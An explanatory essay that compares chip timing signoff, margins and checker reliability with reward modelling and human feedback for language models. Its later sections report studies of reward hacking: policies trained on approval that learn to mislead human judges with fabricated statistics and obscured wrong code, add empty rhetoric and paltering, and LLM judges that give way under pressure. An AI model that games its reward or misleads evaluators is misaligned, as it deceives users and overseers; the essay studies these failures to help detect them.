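A gate's delay depends partly on the transition time of its input, which is how long the signal takes to switch between low and high voltage. When several paths meet at a gate, graph-based analysis keeps the latest arrival and the slowest transition, even if they come from different paths. Path-based analysis follows each path separately, using that path's own arrival and transition times.

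In this example with invented numbers, two paths merge and then pass through one more gate to a storage element, which the signal must reach within 360 picoseconds. The last gate's delay is 40 picoseconds plus half the transition time of its input.

| Analysis | Arrival at last gate | Transition time | Delay of last gate | Final arrival | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path alone | 300 | 20 | 50 | 350 | +10 |
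| Second path alone | 260 | 60 | 70 | 330 | +30 |
| Graph-based | 300 | 60 | 70 | 370 | −10 |

Both paths meet the deadline. Graph-based analysis reports a violation because it combines the first path's arrival with the second path's transition. It can't make the opposite mistake. If a is the arrival at the last gate and d is that gate's delay, then:

max(a₁, a₂) + max(d₁, d₂) ≥ max(a₁ + d₁, a₂ + d₂)

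The graph-based arrival time is never earlier than the later of the two real arrivals, as long as a slower transition never speeds up a gate. Designers therefore know the direction of the error without measuring anything.

The excess carries over from one merge to the next. *Machine Learning-Enabled High-Frequency Low-Power Digital Design Implementation At Advanced Process Nodes*, by Nath and Khandelwal (2021) of the design-software company Synopsys, gives an example in which two signals with transition times of 80 and 110 picoseconds meet at a gate. Graph-based analysis gives a transition time of 90 picoseconds at the gate's output, and path-based analysis gives 75. After two more merges, the signal reaches the storage element with a transition time of 71 picoseconds under graph-based analysis and 61 under path-based analysis.

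Path-based analysis is slow because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of points where paths merge. Kahng, Mallappa and Saul (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Path-Based Slack from Graph-Based Timing Analysis*, timed a commercial signoff tool on public circuits. In its most thorough mode, path-based analysis took 15 times as long as graph-based analysis on the circuit leon3mp and 150 times as long on the larger megaboom. The two methods' results differed by up to 110 picoseconds on megaboom, which has a clock period of 1,200 picoseconds, although the average difference in one set of paths was only 2.6 picoseconds.

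Designers usually rely on graph-based analysis early and run path-based analysis late, on the paths that still fail. By then, according to Kahng and colleagues, the software has already increased the chip's power use and area to fix violations that didn't exist.

### What corners and margins cost

Delays also change with manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. In *"Unobserved Corner" Prediction*, Kahng, Mallappa and colleagues (2019) combined slow, typical and fast transistors with voltages from 0.6 to 1.3 volts and temperatures of −40 and 125 degrees to form the corners for a 28-nanometre technology. A design has to pass at every signoff corner, but teams can analyse only a few until the end. They cover the others with a flat margin, which subtracts the same number of picoseconds from every slack, or they accept a slower clock. Kahng, Mallappa and colleagues note that there is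 no standard method for choosing the mix of these measures, and that all of them lead to overdesign.

With a flat margin of 30 picoseconds, a path with 20 picoseconds to spare counts as a violation, and the software strengthens the path's gates. Stronger gates are larger and use more power. The pessimism also wastes area and power on paths that pass, because the margin understates their spare time and the software leaves in gates that could have been smaller. On paths that really are late, the software repairs more than it needs to.

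Nath and Khandelwal's results suggest the size of part of this loss. They trained a model to predict path-based slack and used the predictions to guide repairs and power savings after routing, on 21 industrial designs in 5- to 16-nanometre technologies. Leakage, the power that transistors draw even when they aren't switching, fell by 2.3 per cent on average and by as much as 11.7 per cent. Area fell by 0.12 per cent, and the largest saving in total power was 1.16 per cent. Run time rose by about 3 per cent, and total negative slack worsened somewhat. These savings are modest, but the baseline was a heavily optimised commercial flow in which, they say, every 1 per cent of total power matters.

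### When a prediction replaces a bound

In their 2018 study, Kahng and colleagues tried to get close to the accuracy of path-based analysis without its run time. They cut each path into overlapping pairs of consecutive gates. For each pair, a model made of 50 decision trees uses 13 measurements, such as gate strength and transition time, to estimate how much sharper the transition would be under path-based analysis. It then estimates how much earlier the signal would arrive. The sum of these arrival-time differences over all pairs is the correction for the path.

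They trained the model on leon3mp after the clock tree and tested it on the same circuit after routing.

| Difference from path-based timing | Graph-based analysis | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.43 ps | 6.06 ps |
| 99th percentile | 26.79 ps | 19.72 ps |
| Maximum | 50.78 ps | 39.46 ps |

In one test, graph-based analysis took 156 seconds and path-based analysis, the exact method, took 1,080. Preparing the data and running the trained model added 195 seconds to the graph-based run, so the whole prediction took about a third as long as path-based analysis.

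However, the two columns measure different kinds of error. Graph-based errors are always pessimistic, so a positive graph-based slack guarantees that the path-based slack is also positive. A predicted slack of +3 doesn't guarantee this, because the prediction may be too optimistic by more than 3, in which case there is a real violation. The table's last row leaves out optimistic errors, because the paper defines the maximum as the worst pessimistic error.

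Kahng and colleagues report optimistic errors separately for the circuit netcard. The worst was 8.21 picoseconds with the type of decision tree they preferred and 18.65 with the alternative. A team could try to make the predictions safe by subtracting a margin of 8.21 picoseconds from every predicted slack. But graph-based analysis was only about 4 to 7 picoseconds too pessimistic on netcard on average, so on a typical path the margin would remove more slack than the prediction recovers. Paths with unusually large pessimism would still gain, so the team could use, for each path, the higher of the graph-based slack and the predicted slack minus the margin. That would be safe as long as no error exceeds 8.21 picoseconds, but the next design might have a larger one.

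The same loss occurs with corners. In the 2019 study, results at 10 corners predicted those at 48 others with a typical error below 0.5 per cent, and 99 per cent of the errors were below 0.6 per cent. The researchers say they do not aim to guarantee correct timing. Neither study proposes skipping the exact analysis at signoff, so an optimistic prediction leads to a late repair rather than a faulty chip.

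### Cautious scores from several reward models

A flat margin, like a fixed offset, can't change how a reward model ranks answers. The discount has to be larger for answers whose scores are less trustworthy. Developers can estimate this by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. They then use one of two rules:

cautious score = lowest score in the ensemble

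cautious score = average score − λ × disagreement

λ is the weight given to disagreement. In this invented example, disagreement is the standard deviation of the three scores and λ is 1.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 1.80 | 1.7 | 1.72 |
| Bad answer that two models overrate | 3.0, 2.8, 0.4 | 2.07 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
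| Bad answer that all three overrate | 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 | 3.90 | 3.8 | 3.82 |

The plain average ranks the second answer above the good one, and both cautious rules correct this. Neither rule helps with the third answer, on which the reward models agree almost perfectly.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that cautious scoring can substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the human labels are noisy. Cautious scoring also works without separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on preferences, treats the change in an answer's probability under each policy as an estimate of the answer's reward, and uses the lowest estimate.

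*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a policy closer to its starting point during a first round of training on stored data can increase reward hacking in a second round, when the policy trains on its own new answers. This happens when the policy reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Developers often assume that a cautious first round makes the second one safer.

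### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from one reward model and evaluates how badly a policy could do if the true rewards differed from the learned ones by up to a set amount. The usual version picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious, and minimise worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same true rewards.

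Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the true rewards may differ from these by 2 points in total.

| Probability of each answer | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The usual version chooses the last row, which splits the probability evenly although the first answer scored higher than the second. The regret version chooses the middle row. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret version's choice is always at least as good in true reward, even if the scores themselves are wrong.

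They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters against a small reward model that agreed with a stronger, gold reward model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The table gives each method's peak gain in gold score, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, with a growing budget | 1.43 |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), no correction | 1.27 |
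| Proximal policy optimisation, no correction | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, plain average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Subtracting the reward models' disagreement worked slightly better than averaging their rewards, but both ensembles did worse than ordinary training on one reward model. Guarding against the worst-case reward did worst. Too much pessimism can evidently hurt a policy more than the errors it is meant to prevent, much as an excessive timing margin wastes power.

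The winning method was set up partly with the gold reward model, which also judged the results. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the initial budget by comparing the proxy with this stronger model on a pilot sample, and using the stronger model to tune the other settings. The budget then grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, on the grounds that the proxy becomes less reliable there. The budget is a measured margin, like the 8.21 picoseconds on netcard, and a developer without a good gold model would have to measure it with human labels.

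### What a bound on reward error would need

The lowest score in an ensemble is a safe estimate if at least one reward model scores the answer no higher than it deserves. In graph-based timing, the inequality for merging paths guarantees safety for every path. Training reward models gives no such guarantee, because they often learn from the same human choices and start from the same language model, so they can all overrate the same answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes earlier work in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to its error, partly for this reason.

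Suppose each of five reward models has a 10 per cent chance of overrating a particular trick. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it one time in 100,000. If half of that 10 per cent comes from a fault in their shared training data, all five overrate it at least one time in 20, and adding more models trained on the same data won't bring the rate below that.

Using judges from different companies helps less than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of language-model judges on the RewardBench benchmark. Leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, so six of them were equivalent to only 1.88 independent judges. Adding five models with downloadable weights raised this to 3.83, because errors overlapped less between the two groups than within each. *Correlated Errors in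 Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, so an ensemble of the most accurate models may share many errors.

Bounds on reward error do exist on paper. Wang and colleagues use one to justify letting the budget grow:

average error ≤ (K + log(average of e^(λ × error) over the starting policy's answers)) / λ

Here K is the policy's divergence from the starting policy, and λ can be any positive number. The second term is the problem, because it depends on errors that nobody has measured, and rare, large errors dominate it. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains the trick described earlier, and that the reward model overrates those answers by 10 points but scores all others correctly. With λ = 1, the second term is log(0.999 + 0.001 × e^10), or about 3.1. But a developer who checks 200 answers will probably never see the trick, and would then estimate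 the term as zero. At a divergence of 2 nats, they would conclude that the average error is at most 2. But a policy at that divergence could use the trick in 39 per cent of its answers, which gives an average error of 3.9.

Statistical confidence limits have a similar gap. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the answer with the highest lower confidence limit on its reward. The method's shortfall from the best choice shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it. This guarantee holds only for large samples that cover the kinds of answers the best policy would write. It accounts for the noise from having few labels, but if most raters are misled by the same confident tone, more of their labels will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

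### Limits that every design has to meet

Signoff stops an optimiser from trading one quality for another. Margins make an estimate safer but don't prevent such trades. A layout with 5 per cent less wire than the others still fails signoff if one signal arrives late. In contrast, AlphaChip's proxy cost is a sum, so shorter wires can make up for more congestion.

A recent test of AI agents shows how far quality and validity can diverge. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gave six agents 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks that ran from a specification to a finished layout. Independent programs checked each layout's function and geometry, plus timing and power for digital circuits and simulated behaviour for analogue ones. Over 396 runs, 25.0 per cent of the final digital submissions and 35.2 per cent of the analogue ones qualified. If each agent attempted every task twice, as the total suggests, 72 of 288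 digital submissions and 38 of 108 analogue ones qualified.

Nearly three quarters of the submissions were unusable. The successful runs improved substantially on the baseline designs, so an average over valid layouts alone would hide these failures and make the agents look capable. Many difficulties arose in the search itself, where agents lost workable designs and earlier gains or couldn't repair faults that the checks had already found. Wong therefore also scores the whole run, giving credit for early improvement and reducing it when intermediate versions fail their checks.

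Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ICLayout-Bench*, built the same distinction into a formula for scoring circuit layouts by AI agents:

score = 100 × G × c₁^w₁ × c₂^w₂ × …

G is 1 if the layout passes every required check and 0 otherwise. Each c is the credit for one goal, such as area or speed, and never exceeds 1. The weights w add up to 1. A low credit reduces the score more when credits are multiplied than when they are averaged. For example, two equally weighted credits of 1 and 0.25 give 0.50 with the product formula and 0.63 with averaging.

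On one amplifier, five of seven submissions passed all the checks and scored between 70 and 96. One of the other two passed the geometry checks but failed at extraction, and received zero. Among those that passed, GPT-6 Astra's layout covered 225.86 square micrometres and GPT-6.1 Sol's covered 239.38. The target was 240, so both received full credit for area, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher, 95.54 to 94.11, on electrical performance. Without the cap on credits, GPT-6 Astra's smaller area would have cut this lead from 1.43 points to 0.05.

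### Vetoes in rubric rewards

Rewards for language models are usually sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for a rubric reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of all positive weights

Criteria for behaviour to avoid carry negative weights, and the score can't go below 0 or above 1. An answer can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting enough easy ones, a problem the paper calls compensation. Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 3 to a correct dose and 1 to each of four easier criteria, such as a clear layout. An answer with the wrong dose that meets all four easy criteria scores 4/7, or 0.57, while an answer that gets only the dose right scores 3/7, or 0.43. Raising the weight on the dose to 5 would fix this case, but adding more easy criteria would bring the problem back.

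The weights can also be misleading. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge's score may rise much more when one criterion is met than when another is. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first adds four times as much to the policy's reward, even with equal weights.

Several training methods use vetoes that work like the G in the layout score. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric reward by a set of pass/fail marks for known tricks, so one violation reduces the reward to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels some criteria as essential and scores each from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. Repetition loops and mixed languages also trigger a veto. In the medical example, a veto on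 the dose would reduce the first answer's score to zero and leave the second's at 0.43.

A veto is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. If a judge wrongly fails 3 per cent of good answers on each of ten essential criteria, and its errors are independent, it would reject 26 per cent of the answers that deserved to pass. A policy can also learn to exploit the judge's errors on an essential criterion, just as it can on any other.

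Vetoes can also remove the training signal. If a policy meets all the essential criteria in only 5 per cent of its answers, and training compares eight answers to each prompt, then all eight score zero on 66 per cent of prompts, with no indication of which came closest to passing. A developer could start with the weighted sum and introduce vetoes once the policy passes more often, or train on the sum and apply the vetoes only when selecting finished answers. Chip design flows take the second approach, with a summed cost during placement and strict limits at signoff.

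## How far the final verdict can itself be trusted

A strict limit at signoff helps only if the measurement behind it is accurate. Signoff results for a finished design and careful human ratings are both estimates, though correlation studies treat them as the truth. A signoff timer predicts how a chip will behave after manufacture, and a rater gives an opinion on an answer after reading it for a few minutes.

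### Two approved timers, one circuit

Before building their learned correction, Han and colleagues compared two signoff timers on identical files describing a circuit, its gates and its wires. Both timers were 2013 versions of leading commercial tools, and factories had approved both for signoff. On some paths, the reported slacks differed by 110 picoseconds. In the most advanced chips of the time, a gap of more than 100 picoseconds equaled the delay of three or four logic stages.

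One path in an image-compression circuit shows how such gaps arise. It has 28 stages, and the clock ticks every 670 picoseconds.

| Picoseconds | Timer A | Timer B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the wire into one gate | 44.7 | 6.2 |
| Delay of the gate | 56.5 | 107.6 |
| Wire and gate together | 101.2 | 113.8 |
| Slack of the whole path | −339 | −588 |

Timer B reports nearly twice as much delay as timer A for the gate and about a seventh as much for the wire. These differences mostly cancel within this stage, but over the whole path the two timers' slacks differ by 249 picoseconds, more than a third of the clock period. The path fails in both timers, so a team would repair it either way, but it would do far more work if it trusted timer B.

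Han and colleagues compared both tools with HSPICE, a more detailed circuit simulator that is far too slow to run on a whole chip. Timer A's gate delays matched the simulator's to within 0.02 picoseconds, while timer B's were further off. Factory approval evidently allowed a good deal of error. These versions are old, and the tools' results may have converged since. The licence terms on benchmarking probably explain why the paper doesn't name the tools and why newer comparisons are hard to find.

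### From signoff to silicon

The simulator is also a model. The factory bases the simulator's description of a transistor on measurements of test chips, and revises it as the process matures. Engineers can find out for certain whether signoff was right only by testing a manufactured chip.

One way to compare the two is to build ring oscillators into the chip. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates that switches continuously, and its frequency shows how fast the gates are. In the example in Synopsys' *Model to Hardware Correlation* (2025), the measured frequency moved closer to the factory's figure for typical transistors as the voltage rose. It ended slightly above that figure but stayed below the one for fast transistors. Design tools enlarge a circuit to stop signals arriving too early on fast chips, and according to Synopsys, they were doing so here for chips that would never exist.

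The error in that case was on the safe side and used extra chip area. But Synopsys sells the product used for the measurement, the example covers only one design, and a loop of gates is weak evidence about long wires.

The share of chips that work the first time the factory makes them is a broader and much blunter measure. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a share of 5 per cent, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Siemens EDA reported 24 per cent for 2022, after about 30 per cent over the previous two decades. The company commissions the survey from Wilson Research Group every two years, according to its page *Industry Data and Surveys*, and has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells verification software.

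Part of the long decline may come from a change of method. Through 2022 the survey drew its participants from industry lists, and since 2024 a sample provider has recruited them. The companion paper *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore warns against comparing exact values across the change. But the fall from 14.4 to 5 per cent happened under the new method. According to the executive summary of the 2026 study, 320 participants worked on custom chips. If all of them answered, 5 per cent is 16 people, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. However, the sample leans towards processors and AI accelerators, and more such projects would lower the figure even if no team got worse.

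None of these percentages measures how often timing signoff fails. Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins, in which the team corrects the design and manufactures it again. Timing also contributes, as do firmware, power, safety and security. A chip can meet every deadline and still compute the wrong thing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, a Synopsys executive says that the 2024 survey traced 70 per cent of respins to design errors caused by changes in the specification. The executive adds that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so a failed first chip may still fit the planned schedule.

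*Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* bears more on the limits of checking in general. It describes how a product can pass every separate check and still fail, because hardware, software and workload interact in ways that no team's written requirements covered. Signoff can miss these failures because it can only enforce stated requirements.

### Same method, different verdict

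Final results also vary when nothing important has changed. Cheng and colleagues measured this variation in nine from-scratch AlphaChip runs on the 7-nanometre Ariane, using each of three random seeds three times.

| Seed | Proxy cost in three runs | TNS in the same runs (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.947, 0.934, 0.946 | −133.6, −59.9, −123.8 |
| 222 | 0.940, 0.945, 0.943 | −84.6, −163.4, −127.4 |
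| 333 | 0.965, 0.953, 0.964 | −164.1, −228.0, −355.0 |

Proxy cost averages 0.949 with a standard deviation of 0.010, or about 1 per cent of the mean. Total negative slack (TNS) averages −160 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 88, or 55 per cent of the mean. With seed 333, two layouts whose proxy costs differ by 0.001 have TNS values of −164 and −355 nanoseconds.

Another test changed only the seed of the program that groups standard cells into clusters, before simulated annealing placed the macros. Four of the five seeds gave a WNS between −95 and −104 picoseconds, and the fifth gave −398. The fifth layout also had the worst proxy cost, at 0.937 against 0.917 to 0.923 for the others, but a rise of about 2 per cent was only a weak sign of a timing violation about four times as large.

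Variation on this scale can reverse a comparison between methods. In the main results for this version of Ariane, pre-trained AlphaChip has a better TNS than annealing (−105 against −141). But the annealing figure is the worst of ten seeds, and their average, −94, is better than AlphaChip's result. Pre-trained AlphaChip has only one run here, which may also be unusually good or bad, so these two single figures are not a sound basis for ranking the methods.

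Some of this may reflect real differences in quality rather than measurement noise, because each run produced a different layout and some layouts may be worse in ways the proxy misses. To separate the two, a team would have to send one layout through the final flow several times with changes too small to matter. It could change the clock period by one picosecond or the chip's width by the smallest possible step. Cheng and colleagues mention both changes and note that even these alter the commercial placer's output.

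### How noise lowers a measured correlation

Noise in the verdict makes every proxy look worse than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who gave his name to the rank correlation, published the formula in 1904:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of verdict)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects lasting differences between the items. It equals the correlation between two sets of measurements of the same items. A formula such as HPWL gives the same value every time, so its reliability is 1 and only the verdict's reliability matters.

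Suppose the true TNS of layouts has a standard deviation of 60 nanoseconds, and the flow adds random variation with the same standard deviation. The reliability of one run is then 60² / (60² + 60²) = 0.5. A proxy that has a correlation of 0.60 with true TNS would show a correlation of 0.60 × √0.5 = 0.42 with the TNS from a single run. Averaging several runs of each layout would recover most of the lost correlation.

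| Runs averaged for each layout | Reliability of the average | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Noise in TNS probably doesn't explain by itself why AlphaChip's proxy cost predicted TNS so poorly on thirty layouts of Ariane. The tau of 0.09 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.14. If half the variation in TNS were noise, the true correlation would still be only 0.20. For a true correlation of 0.70 to appear as 0.14, 96 per cent of the variation would have to be noise, and then no fast score could predict TNS well. The small sample is a better reason to doubt the result.

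Chip designers can also benefit from this variation. A team can run the flow ten times and keep the best result, because the factory will build the wiring from that run. A lucky rating has no such benefit, because full marks from a careless reader don't improve a poor answer.

### How steady human ratings are

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in the PRISM collection of human ratings received scores across the whole scale. The paper argues that people often have no real preference about a routine reply, such as a greeting or a plain fact, and produce one because the form requires it. The order of the answers and what the rater saw earlier can then determine the score. The paper recommends randomising the order and asking some raters the same question twice. Repeating a question is the direct way to measure the reliability in Spearman's formula,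 but few chip-style studies of reward models do so.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences used to train reward models. Fifty participants each compared pairs of answers from an existing training collection and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One had chosen a passage linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected text, which called Lucifer a planet.

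That result is weaker evidence against labels than it sounds, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling. The page also showed one text without the other beside it, so forgetting or politeness could explain why some participants said nothing. Some explanations described the answer the participant had originally picked. In the ordinary comparisons, which are more useful here, participants agreed with the collection's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, while the collection's creators had reported 63 per cent agreement between researchers and annotators. If two raters are equally good and err independently, 63 per cent agreement means that each picks the better answer about 75 per cent of the time, and 56.1 per cent agreement means about 67 per cent.

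Wu then swapped labels at random to see how such noise affects reward models. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved in a small reward model once 16 per cent of labels were wrong, and in a larger one once 33 per cent were.

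The shrinking gap is partly a correct response to noise. Suppose people prefer one answer 95 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a gap of 2.9 points. If 16 per cent of the labels are swapped at random, that answer is preferred in only 80 per cent of them, and the correct gap falls to 1.4. But the ranking of answers also changed, which wouldn't happen if every gap shrank in proportion. Noise in the closest pairs, where people are least sure, did far more damage than the same amount in easy ones.

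Most worryingly, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, at which point the labels carry no information. The proxy score of the best of 64 answers still climbed as usual, but quality, as measured by the reward model with clean labels, did not improve.

### Wrong answers that win approval

Having many people rate the same answer averages out random disagreement, but not the weaknesses that raters share. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or wordy. Their own experiment tested whether ordinary training teaches a policy to exploit such weaknesses.

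The researchers used two tasks in which they could establish the truth without relying on the judges. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had up to ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the policy had written the answer or program.

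For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from general votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the policy when its program passed the two simplest tests. The table gives the results before and after training.

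| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the policies' true accuracy, but between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors afterwards. On the reading task with the first reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain the errors, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

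The trained policies produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more believable fabricated evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which made them hard to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive, because training makes approved answers more likely regardless of why they were approved.

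The time limit was three minutes, but an average reader would need about 15 minutes to finish the passages, which run to about 5,000 tokens. That limit may be realistic for paid labelling, but the reading results probably overstate how easily a policy could mislead someone who had read the passage. The policies were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and the reward for programs was cruder than a real reward model. A control run still supports the main conclusion. Policies trained on true correctness became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often.

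In the programming data, a larger panel would also help only a little. Two evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, and a single evaluator's had a correlation of 0.49 with true correctness. By Spearman's formula, the average of an unlimited number of evaluators would reach only 0.49 / √0.63, or about 0.62. The remaining gap to a perfect correlation comes from mistakes that the evaluators share. The two-test reward predicted the evaluators' judgements better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49.

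*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern when it compared a language model before and after training on feedback. Afterwards, more than 80 per cent of the model's answers received the evaluators' top rating, a 48 per cent increase. On a test about selling products, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with literally true statements).

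Using language models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When explicitly pressed to change its choice, the median model did so 91 per cent of the time. The pressure came from the experimenter rather than the answers being compared, but a judge also reads the answers as input, so an answer could contain text that applies similar pressure.

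### Help for the judges

Besides giving human judges more time, developers can give them help from language models. Wen and colleagues list four kinds: splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, writing critiques, and staging debates. They point out that most studies had not tested these aids on errors that mislead people, the kind that matter here. An automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

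Wu suggests asking raters how confident they are, checking whether their choices are consistent, and having them state their criteria before they choose. These measures are sensible and take little effort, but the paper doesn't test them. They would also do more to reduce careless choices than to stop a careful reader from believing a false statistic.

The evidence is clearest for tests that the policy has never trained against. People working without a time limit wrote the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, and these exposed faulty programs that the evaluators had passed. A developer can also keep a set of answers that experts have found wrong after a slow check, and measure how often ordinary raters accept them. With 100 wrong answers from the policy before training and 100 from after, a rise in acceptance from 41 to 65 per cent would be about 3.5 times its standard error.

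### An answer can persuade its judge

A layout affects a timing tool's result only through its geometry, not through persuasion. An answer gives a reader evidence about its quality and also influences what the reader believes. Training on approval strengthens both effects, because either one raises the score.

Safeguards that rely on human verdicts can fail if training makes wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and people accept 80 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Approval is 55 per cent. If training raises acceptance of wrong answers to 48 per cent and changes nothing else, approval rises to 64 per cent. A developer who waits for human ratings to fall before stopping would keep training, and fresh labels from the same raters would train the next reward model to score the misleading answers highly.

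Placers may also exploit flaws in their tools. Han and colleagues found that two timers' delay estimates for a single gate could differ by more than 300 picoseconds when the gate's load and input signal were extreme. An optimiser that relied on the more optimistic timer might well drift towards such gates, much as Chen and Han's layouts drifted out of their predictor's range. An optimiser can exploit a checker's flaws without persuading it, and a false pass caused by a faulty delay table is just as false as one obtained by persuasion.

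But a timer's error on a given gate stays the same until someone changes the software. Engineers can reproduce it, compare it with a circuit simulator, and correct it for every later design. Another timer with different code may not have the same error, whereas a second human reader often has the same weakness as the first, as the limit of 0.62 suggests. The developer who spot-checks the results may have it too. This difference is smaller where a reader can check a claim without relying on the answer, by running a program or opening the cited source.

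Manufactured chips provide a later test that does not depend on any tool's approval. If signoff passes a path that is too slow, the chip fails at its intended speed, and the team learns that the verdict was wrong. Finding errors this way is expensive, and it does not catch all of them. The factory makes only the layouts that passed, so the team seldom learns whether signoff rejected a good one, and some faults appear only under conditions that nobody tried.

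Some answers get a comparable test. A program runs or crashes, and a forecast comes true or doesn't. A treatment recommendation also has an outcome, but that outcome may take years to appear and may have several causes. For a summary of a dispute, a piece of criticism or advice on whether to leave a job, there may never be a result that shows the judge was wrong. The person who took the advice never sees how the other choice would have turned out, and a persuasive answer may also shape how they look back on the choice they made.
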